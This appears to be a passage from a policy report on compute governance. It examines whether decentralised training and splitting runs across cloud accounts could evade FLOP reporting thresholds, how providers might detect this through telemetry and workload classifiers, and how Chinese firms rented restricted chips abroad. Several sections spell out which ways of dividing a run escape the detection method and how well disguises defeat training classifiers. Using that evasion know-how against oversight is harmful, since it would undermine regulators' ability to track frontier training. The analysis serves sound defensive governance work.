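Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research used much weaker machines, training an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, on 330 of them over 40 days. Most had consumer graphics cards and held only some of the model's layers. The system used a form of pipeline parallelism that compressed the intermediate results about a hundredfold. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralised H100 cluster, and the final loss was close to that of a centralised run.

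For comparison, the open-source project Marin began training a much larger model on a single cluster in August 2026. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and training is planned to take three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a total of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems with 72 chips each. The full run therefore takes more than five times as much computation as Covenant-72B, on fewer than 800 well-connected chips.

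The table uses the formula C = 6ND where the developer does not give a total.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Links between sites | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s | Internet | Similar to a conventional model with similar compute |
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | Internet | Poor for its compute |
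| Decoupled DiLoCo test, 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 groups of Google chips | Google's network | 69.8 against 70.1 on text tests |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330, mostly consumer machines | Internet | Slightly higher loss, 63% of the efficiency |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 servers with 8 B200s | Internet | Similar to K2 on most tests |
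| Marin, 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion planned | 2.7 × 10^24 | 792 chips in one cluster | None needed | Is ordinary training |

Psyche Consilience and Covenant-72B both passed 10^23 FLOP, the level that European guidelines treat as a sign of a general-purpose model. None of these internet runs came near the higher thresholds for the most capable models. Covenant-72B used about 5 percent of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 0.5 percent of the Californian one. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that one of the largest new data centres could sustain 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which comes to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than 5,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

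The gap between decentralised and frontier training may narrow. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It expects bandwidth to be manageable even at frontier scale, but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade. That doubt applies to networks that depend on volunteers and small contributors. A company with $20 million or $30 million for cloud rental can pay for 10^25 FLOP and only has to make the machines work together.

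### Hundreds of small accounts

Every copy of the model has to fit in the memory of the machines that train it. A common rule of thumb allows 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, their updates and the running averages. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters at most, and eight B200s can hold about 90 billion. The 100-billion-parameter model fits on neither without measures such as moving some of the data to the server's ordinary memory.

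A developer could get past this barrier at the European threshold. A 72-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP after 23 trillion tokens, only somewhat more than Marin plans to use. At 10^26 FLOP, even a 90-billion-parameter model would need 185 trillion tokens, so a developer would normally choose a larger model. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse, because their compute depends on the active parameters but their memory depends on all of them. Marin's model would need more than a hundred H100s to hold one copy during training. The developer could spread each copy over many accounts, as Pluralis did with its volunteers, but no one has shown this for a model near that size.

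Using more copies also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute for the same performance. By the same extrapolation, 400 copies would need about three times as much. The figures for 400 and 10,000 copies are rough guesses, since the study tested no more than eight. They may also be too high for large models, because the penalty shrank as the models grew. At 2.4 billion parameters, using eight copies was like losing about 20 percent of the compute.

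Wasted operations count toward a threshold as much as useful ones, so this inefficiency does not keep a developer below it. A developer with 400 accounts could pass 10^25 FLOP and get a model that a conventional run could have produced with a third of the compute.

Communication also grows with the number of accounts. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded every other participant's update. With 400 participants instead of 20, each would download about 6,300 gigabits per round. At 4 Gbit/s, that would take 26 minutes, which is longer than the 20 minutes of training between exchanges. A central program that merges the updates would avoid this, but it would have to handle traffic from all 400 participants.

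Failures are less of an obstacle than they used to be. At the rate in Meta's run, 3,200 H100s would be interrupted about every 16 hours. In ordinary training, each interruption stops every chip, but with the newer methods it stops only the affected copy of the model. Pluralis-8B kept training through 607 departures in 40 days, so the software could probably cope with a cloud provider closing a few accounts each month. The developer would still have to replace the lost chips.

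A developer that controls all the accounts can also trust the results from every machine, which makes its job easier than an open project's. Covenant had to check participants' updates for errors and cheating, and on average used the work of only 17 of its 24 active participants. The single developer would still have to keep hundreds of servers from different providers running the same software.

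### A few large sites

Most of these difficulties shrink if the developer uses a handful of large clusters. Each can hold a big model, the loss from having several copies is small, and only a few links must carry updates. Four clusters like Marin's could supply about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. Nobody has publicly reported a run of that size using low-communication training across separately rented sites, but such a run would combine things developers have already done at smaller scale. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take nearly forty such clusters, or a few much larger ones.

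Kryś and colleagues distinguish large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The large companies train at a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a company can build dedicated fibre between its sites, which someone renting from several unrelated providers normally can't. The renter would depend on low-communication methods, but would need far fewer sites than a community project.

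Seferis and Fist thought decentralised training was unlikely to help a developer hide a frontier run, partly because the experiments they cited had used only four servers and models of about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B and Google's 12-billion-parameter run have weakened that argument. They also argued that each piece of a divided frontier run would be a very large job, which is still true.

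### Work that needs little contact

Some of the work of making a model is easier to divide than the main training run. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the attempts takes much of the compute, and the machines that do it only have to run the model. They need new parameters from time to time but can use a version several steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used this method to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Small accounts suit this work much better than the main run, although California counts the operations towards the model's total compute.

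Developers can also train parts of a model separately and join them later. Seferis and Fist cite work that trains the experts of a mixture-of-experts model independently, then combines them with a final round of fine-tuning. They consider this the one real gap in their detection method, but note that nobody has tested it near the frontier. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a looser arrangement in which six openly available models improved each other's answers and together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat responses. No model in such a group needs to pass the threshold. But the result comes from one test in 2024, and a group of small models can fall well short of a large one on harder tasks.

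Developers with the tools for decentralised training don't always use them. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting.

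## How a divided training job could be detected

Every cloud provider used in a divided training run keeps records of how its machines are used. To detect the run, someone has to recognise the separate jobs as AI training, add up their compute and find out that they belong to one developer. Providers can already do most of the adding up, but linking the jobs to one developer is harder, especially if the developer uses several providers and hides its ownership of the accounts.

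### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues list several kinds of information, besides the billing records of chips and hours, that providers hold without reading a customer's code or data. To keep a cluster running, providers measure its power use and the traffic between its servers, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves the cluster, sometimes to charge for it.

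Power readings can give a closer estimate of training compute than chip-hours, because a chip draws more power when it calculates more. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test on two V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The author ran small training jobs in 88 configurations and estimated the FLOP from the chips' power use, their memory activity and the traffic between them. The best method had a median error of 10.4 percent. A simple formula based on power alone had an error of 12.9 percent, and adding memory activity and traffic to that formula made it less accurate.

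The estimator was less accurate in tests on jobs designed to mislead it. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to be 9.4 × 10^25, just under the Californian threshold. A regulator could allow for this by examining runs well below the threshold, but would then have to examine more of them.

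Servers that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job, so a provider can use network traffic to link them even if it can't tell what the job is. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to or from the internet. A run divided between sites would also produce traffic between those sites, because they have to exchange updates.

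### One provider or several

A provider that hosts all the accounts can see from its records that several of them rented the same kind of server in the same week, that they send each other data, and that they all slow down when one of them fails. Heim and colleagues therefore expect a single provider to link the accounts fairly easily, although it would first have to start comparing its measurements across customers.

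If a job is split across several providers, no single provider can see all of it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them from each of four companies. Each company supplies 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. Each can see that a customer keeps 500 chips busy for about six months and exchanges data with addresses outside the company's network, but not what is at those addresses.

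Kryś and colleagues think that the volume of data and the addresses might reveal a divided training job, but that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system that would let providers exchange records without revealing their customers' secrets.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud company's many customers may all be working for a single actor. That is sensible for an inspector who suspects a government of breaking a treaty, but a cloud company with thousands of honest customers needs some evidence before it treats two customers as one.

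### A method for adding up the pieces

Seferis and Fist set out a method for detecting compute structuring. It depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. These providers can measure each job's compute, bandwidth and data traffic without reading the customer's data.
3. They can identify their customers through KYC checks.
4. They report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a central body, possibly under identifiers instead of legal names.
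5. The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Because of the last assumption, Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if it forces a developer who wants to avoid detection to train for three years or more, even if secret training remains possible.

The method has two steps. In the classification step, the provider labels each job. If the customer says that the job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise it compares three measurements with fixed limits:

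- **Total compute.** For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for each job, so that the provider notices pieces as small as a hundredth of the whole.
- **Rate of computation.** This limit should be so low that nobody working below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years.
- **Bandwidth between servers.** This limit should match the speed of the links that connect modern AI chips.

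A job counts as "training" if it reaches all three limits, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

Seferis and Fist give no figure for the rate, but it follows from their description. Three years is about 94.7 million seconds, so for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 94,700,000 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s

About 2,700 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed reach that rate. The table shows how the limits apply to four ways of dividing a 10^26 FLOP run. The simultaneous jobs run for 90 days.

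| How the developer divides the run | Compute per job | Total of 10^24 FLOP or more? | Rate above the limit? | Fast links between servers? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 jobs in a row, on 8,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training |
| 40 jobs at once, each on 800 H100s | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | Potentially training |
| 500 jobs at once, each on 64 H100s | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Potentially training |
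| 4,000 jobs at once, each on 8 H100s | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | No | No | No, each job has one server | Non-training |

In the adding-up step, the provider or central body collects all of one customer's jobs that the classification step flagged. For every period in which the customer was active, it adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another, then the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two totals. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined rate reaches the rate limit, it marks the customer for inspection.

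The ten consecutive jobs in the table show how this works. At 40 percent of peak speed, 8,000 H100s take about 37 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the whole run takes about a year. Each job is ten times above the 10^24 limit. If one identified customer ran all ten, the sum is:

10 × 10^25 FLOP = 10^26 FLOP

This reaches the threshold, so the customer is marked for inspection. The rate test would mark the customer much earlier, during the first job, because the 8,000 chips perform about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, three times the limit. Splitting the run into a hundred shorter jobs would not prevent this, because the rate would stay the same.

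### How well the method would work

Seferis and Fist make their case by reasoning through the possible scenarios. They did not run the method on real or simulated usage records, so there is no measured false-alarm rate.

This method will produce some false alarms because the three limits can't separate training from other heavy uses of AI chips. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 3,000 H100s exceeds the rate limit, and a university with a few well-connected servers exceeds the bandwidth limit. The adding-up step would clear the university, whose total is small, but not the chatbot company. It would also flag a company that trained ten unrelated models with 10^25 FLOP each, because it adds up consecutive jobs without checking that they contributed to the same model.

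Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect some companies needlessly than miss a dangerous run, and they expect few companies to be large enough to matter. That is reasonable if an inspection only means asking a large customer what it is doing. It would be much less acceptable if providers cut off customers until they proved their innocence.

A training job is hard to disguise from this method because a developer can add fake activity but can't reduce the compute that the training needs. Seferis and Fist say that developers can't reduce the bandwidth it needs either, but that claim is weaker because low-communication training has greatly reduced the traffic needed between sites.

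Identifying the customer is a bigger difficulty. The adding-up step starts with a customer's identifier, so it works only if the provider already knows which accounts belong to that customer. Seferis and Fist consider this realistic because providers record names, billing addresses and card details, but the ordinary sign-up checks described earlier rarely establish who owns a company. If providers share reports but each makes up its own identifiers, the same customer will look like a different one at every provider. The identifier would have to come from something common to all of them, such as the registration number of the customer's ultimate parent company.

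A missing link between accounts does more harm when the pieces are small. If ten unconnected companies each ran one of the ten consecutive jobs, none of them would reach 10^26 FLOP, but each would exceed the rate limit. An inspector would therefore look at every job and could ask whether it started from an existing model and where that model came from. Detection is hard when forty apparently unrelated customers each run an 800-chip job at the same time, because no customer reaches either limit.

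Detection might improve by looking for data exchanged between any two customers, instead of starting with one customer's jobs. The exchange would connect the accounts even if they were under different names. A single provider could try this within its own network. Covering several providers would require them to report the addresses that their customers' machines communicate with, which goes further than reporting large jobs and raises more privacy concerns. The method would also do little to connect consecutive jobs, because a checkpoint crosses the network only once between one job and the next.

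The 4,000 single-server jobs are never added up, even if one known customer runs them all. The provider can easily fix this by totaling each customer's chip-hours without classifying any jobs. But this fix doesn't work if the accounts are not linked, because each looks like any other small customer's account.

### What decentralised training changes

Seferis and Fist concede that their method could fail if a developer can train a model with almost no communication between the jobs, and that detection would be even harder if the jobs could also be very small. They argue that smaller reductions in communication would not hide a run, because even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be conspicuous for a frontier model and the exchanges would happen at regular intervals.

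The earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model gives an idea of the amounts. One full update is 200 GB, and the run has about 500,000 steps:

200 GB × 500,000 = 100 million GB, or 100 petabytes

Seferis and Fist would set the limit for data exchange a few orders of magnitude below the normal amount. If the normal amount is 100 petabytes, a thousandth of it is 100 terabytes. If the developer synchronised every 30 steps and compressed the updates as Lidin and colleagues did for Covenant-72B, each copy of the model would send about 46 terabytes over the 88 days, or 48 Mbit/s on average. The limit would have to be lower than 100 terabytes to detect this, but a lower limit would also flag more ordinary customers, who move tens of terabytes when they copy datasets or serve many users.

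The regular timing may be a better clue than the volume, but it is not reliable. INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably obscure the pattern. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers monitoring internet traffic a weak countermeasure and has more confidence in chip tracking and whistleblowers.

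Covenant-72B, whose participants each used a single server, is fairly close to the situation Seferis and Fist worried about, but its total compute is less than half the limit they suggest for a single job. A run above the European threshold would be more practical on a few large clusters, and the method is still useful against those if their owners are known.

### Telling training from other work

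Better workload classification would reduce the false alarms. If a provider could tell that the chatbot company was using its chips only to answer questions, nobody would need to inspect the company.

Early results were encouraging but came from easy conditions. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. They doubt that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. These tests also did not include customers trying to mislead the classifier, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as unsolved in 2024.

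Two studies from 2026 did test it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from laptop processors to the B200. They took nine readings every second that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these reveals the customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the job. Given 30 seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

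Training is recognisable because it includes the backward pass, which running a finished model doesn't require. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A developer can spread this energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it.

A single measurement is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 configurations that involved no training, and 35 percent of them had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training. Their classifier also uses how the readings change over time.

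They then tried to defeat the classifier with twenty families of disguise over five rounds, retraining it after each round. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs did badly, and some disguises cut its detection rate below 20 percent. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The most useful figures are for disguises it had not been trained on. It detected 95.2 percent of these on average, or 92.2 percent when the tests included attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Those attackers used two families of disguise, and it detected 87 percent of one but only 43 percent of the other. A provider using such a classifier would have to keep its details secret and keep updating it.

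The same study gives a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Hidden training jobs are probably rare, so even at that rate most flags could be false. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs that are not training and ten that are. It would wrongly flag about 31 and correctly flag about ten, so about three out of four flagged jobs would not be training. Checking each job repeatedly over several weeks should remove random errors, but not the errors caused by other jobs that consistently look like training.

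In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power use from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished between training AI models, running them and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's parameters.

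Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. For each one, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 percent on the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. If a 10^25 FLOP run on rented H100s slowed by the same amount, it would cost between $26 million and $81 million, instead of $19 million to $25 million. The extra chip-hours would also make the job look larger in the billing records.

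Both studies tested conditions that differ from those in a real cloud. Rahman and Tajdari used single servers with at most eight chips and trained models no larger than 70 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters. Each of their training recordings contained at least one complete update, but a large run may take 15 seconds per step, so a five-second recording could easily miss the update. Their recordings of AI use also left out the usual process of generating an answer one token at a time. Classifiers will need retraining as developers change their methods and hardware.

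However, a developer with many small accounts would rent small servers, so the results are relevant to that case. Correctly labeling a workload as training is less useful there, because thousands of honest customers each train small models on a single server. A provider that learns 400 accounts are all training something still doesn't know whether they are training the same model.

Classification is more useful for checking what large customers say. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the kinds of cluster that could efficiently train a frontier model, then ask every customer who rents one to declare its purpose. The provider would run the classifier on those clusters and follow up when the result contradicted the declaration or was uncertain. Few customers rent clusters that large, so a person could look into each doubtful case.

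### Readings that outsiders can trust

A classifier's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its readings. In an ordinary cloud rental, the customer controls its own software but not the underlying machine, so the provider can usually trust its own readings. A regulator or another provider has to trust the company that took them. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company may have strong reasons to help falsify reports if it is also the AI developer or the developer's close partner. In a GPU marketplace, the machines may belong to owners nobody knows much about.

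Chip-based attestation is meant to solve this problem. The chip signs a statement about its own state or activity with a secret key built into the hardware, so an outsider can check that the statement is genuine. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier would need readings from a part of the chip that its operator can't alter. The chip would have to sign them in a way that prevents anyone from reusing old readings. The monitoring software would also need protection, since an operator could otherwise replace it with a version that never reports training.

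Current chips can't reliably record how much work they have done. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that someone with full control of the server can reset or forge its counters. Nvidia's confidential computing mode protects a customer's data while the chip processes it, but it wasn't designed to record how much work the chip did. The paper also reports that researchers have broken this mode cheaply, and Nvidia does not claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks.

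Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building attestation of code and data into chips and servers would take two to four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a narrower option, in which hardware would detect when a model's parameters keep changing in memory, as they do in training but not in ordinary use. It estimates that this option is less than three years away. Older chips would remain in use for years after that, and a developer could rent those instead.

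Monfared and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need trusted hardware. An outside party sends the chip a calculation that should take a known time. If the answer comes late, the chip was probably busy with something else. They tested several kinds of calculation, including large matrix multiplications like those in AI models, as well as a check on whether data is in the chip's own memory. The tests use power and compete with the customer's work. They can show that a chip is busy, but not that it is training a model. The researchers present them as rough indicators rather than proof.

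The external probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested is harder to fake than a software reading, but someone has to install it and probably watch over it on site. A cloud company could do this in its own data centres. It would be a major undertaking for a regulator if the run used 32,000 chips spread across dozens of companies, unless one sensor could cover a whole rack. Neither study tested whether one could.

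Even trustworthy readings would show only what each chip did. To connect the parts of a divided run, the signed record would also need information about the model, such as a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the model's parameters at the start and end of each job. If the last fingerprint from one account matched the first from another, a regulator would know that the second job had continued the first, without seeing the model or knowing who owned either account. Copies trained at the same time would match whenever they synchronised. But even a tiny change to the parameters would change an exact fingerprint and prevent a match.

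## How restricted companies have obtained cloud compute in practice

Since October 2022, the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese AI companies have looked for computing power abroad. In the best-documented cases, they rented thousands of chips at a time under large contracts rather than through small self-service accounts.

These companies were dealing with export controls, which depend mainly on who receives the chips and where, rather than on the amount of computing, as a reporting threshold does. Until November 2026, a Chinese company renting abroad could use as many chips as it could pay for, so it gained nothing by splitting up the work. The cases are therefore good evidence of how restricted customers find suppliers, but weaker evidence of how they would hide the size of a job.

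### Why overseas rental was lawful

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, whether the agency's regulations covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not apply to supplying computing capacity, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Nor was the provider the exporter if a foreign user sent the results of a computation abroad. Since the service fell outside the regulations, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

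An American provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help to develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Sending the customer controlled software or technical data also counted as an export. The opinion relied on the company's account of the facts, including its statement that a provider can't see which application a customer is running. Providers can now infer much more from their usage records.

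The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. Customers send data to the server and get processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Neither opinion mentions training AI models, but together they left Chinese companies free to rent chips they could not buy.

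Some lawmakers read the rules the same way. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). The House has passed a bill he introduced in 2025 to cover remote access.

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed its position in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which updated the earlier opinions and warned that giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for AI training might require a licence. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* explains that this applied when a party knew, or had reason to know, that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Akin's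 *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models even if the company had broken no rule.

Ordinary commercial rental generally remained lawful after that. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, so the government may dispute some past deals.

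### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection is a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. It owns Nvidia B200 chips in a data centre near Osaka and rents computing power to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Benzinga (2025).

The trade newspaper DIGITIMES reports that Datasection bought 625 servers with 5,000 B200s and planned a second site in Sydney with 10,000 of the newer B300s. A news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC values the customer's three-year contracts at $406 million for Osaka and $800 million for Sydney. MEXC is a weak source, but its figures agree with the Financial Times' total of more than $1.2 billion from one large customer, cited in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*.

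Datasection has publicly described this customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Barron's identified it as Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm it, saying "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable, which carried the same story. Nvidia replied that the export rules deliberately allow approved companies to build and run clouds outside the restricted countries.

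Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 5,000 B200s could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 26 days and the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 257 days. One customer at one site could therefore pass both thresholds within a three-year contract.

The price was also good. If the Osaka contract covers all 5,000 chips for the full three years, the customer pays:

$406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours) ≈ $3.09 per chip-hour

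That is about a third of the $9.52 market price for a B200 in late November 2026, although the two prices are more than a year apart.

### INF Tech and Indosat

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, is a much smaller customer than Tencent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Wall Street Journal found that the startup had gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Jakarta, and lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal.

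Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought the racks after securing its customer in Shanghai, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*. The chips stayed in Indonesia, despite that headline. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the exact number is probably 2,304.

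Inspur, a Chinese technology company that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to the Journal's investigation. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) cites a corporate-data firm that describes Aivres as Inspur's American subsidiary. Nvidia would need a licence to sell to Inspur, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy chips freely because it was based in California and recorded its sales as a US company. Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the Times.

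### Megaspeed

The third case, Megaspeed, involves both rental and alleged smuggling. Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that began in 2023 as the overseas operation of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Trade records obtained by The New York Times show that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of the shipments came from Aivres.

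Megaspeed sent the chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The Thai news site Thairath Online names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as a key client and says US rules permitted such rentals when the chips were used outside China.

The purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. According to corporate records, the owner is a shell company belonging to Megaspeed's Singaporean director. When Times reporters traced the shell company's address to an accounting firm, the staff there did not know how to reach him.

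US officials also suspect that Megaspeed sent some of the chips on to China, which would have broken US law regardless of how it acquired them. A BIS official who visited a data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that officials also noticed that the chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the data-centre capacity it had disclosed. When the Times published its investigation in October 2025, officials had no conclusive evidence that chips had been diverted.

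Megaspeed told the Times that it complied with all applicable laws. Nvidia said its employees had visited the company that same week and found no evidence of diversion. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) later disclosed in a joint statement that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before the visit.

The Justice Department has since taken over the case as a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, who is not related to him.

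| | Tencent | INF Tech | Megaspeed's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Datasection (Japan) | Indosat (Indonesia), supplied by Aivres | Megaspeed (Singapore) and its subsidiary Speedmatrix |
| Location | Osaka; Sydney planned | Jakarta | Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Chips | 5,000 B200s; 10,000 B300s planned | About 2,300 | Probably tens of thousands, judging by their cost |
| Money | Rental contracts of about $1.2 billion | Racks cost about $100 million | Hardware cost nearly $2 billion |
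| Legal status before November 2026 | Rental generally lawful | Lawful, according to lawyers | Rental generally lawful; alleged diversion to China under criminal investigation |

### Large contracts and intermediaries

In each case an intermediary bought chips in bulk and rented out the computing power. Datasection and Indosat each did so for a particular customer. This gave the customers thousands of chips in one place, without quota requests or the slow links between separately rented machines. Renting Osaka's 625 servers through single-server accounts would have required 625 approvals and brought no legal benefit.

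The customers put other companies between themselves and Nvidia, but that doesn't necessarily hide them from whoever runs the machines. Datasection must know who is paying it hundreds of millions of dollars, even if its chief executive won't say who in public. A rule requiring cloud companies to report large foreign customers would probably have revealed the Osaka rental, if it applied to Japanese companies.

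The Megaspeed case is a reason not to rely too much on identity checks, even for very large customers. Nvidia knew the company well and had examined its ownership, yet Megaspeed's links to China were still in dispute after it had bought nearly $2 billion of hardware. The official investigation began in 2024 and has lasted long enough for several typical training runs.

The published accounts of these deals rely on trade records, corporate filings, site visits and people who knew about the business. None describes anyone discovering a customer by measuring chip activity. Network monitoring may also miss data that customers bring in physically. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for training AI models in local data centres. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports*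 (2025).

### Evidence of splitting across small accounts

None of these cases involved training split across small accounts to avoid a threshold. The PurpleUrchin miners and the customers behind the fraudulent Claude accounts used thousands of accounts, but neither used them to rent chips for training. Research on compute structuring has not established whether anyone has tried it on a training run.

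Developers have also had little reason to split training runs across accounts, since the US reporting proposal never took effect and splitting a run does not remove the duties under the European and Californian laws. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that no one has done it, because a successful scheme would stay hidden. Large deals are also more likely to be documented, because a $100 million shipment of servers leaves customs records for a journalist to find, while renting an existing server through a website does not.

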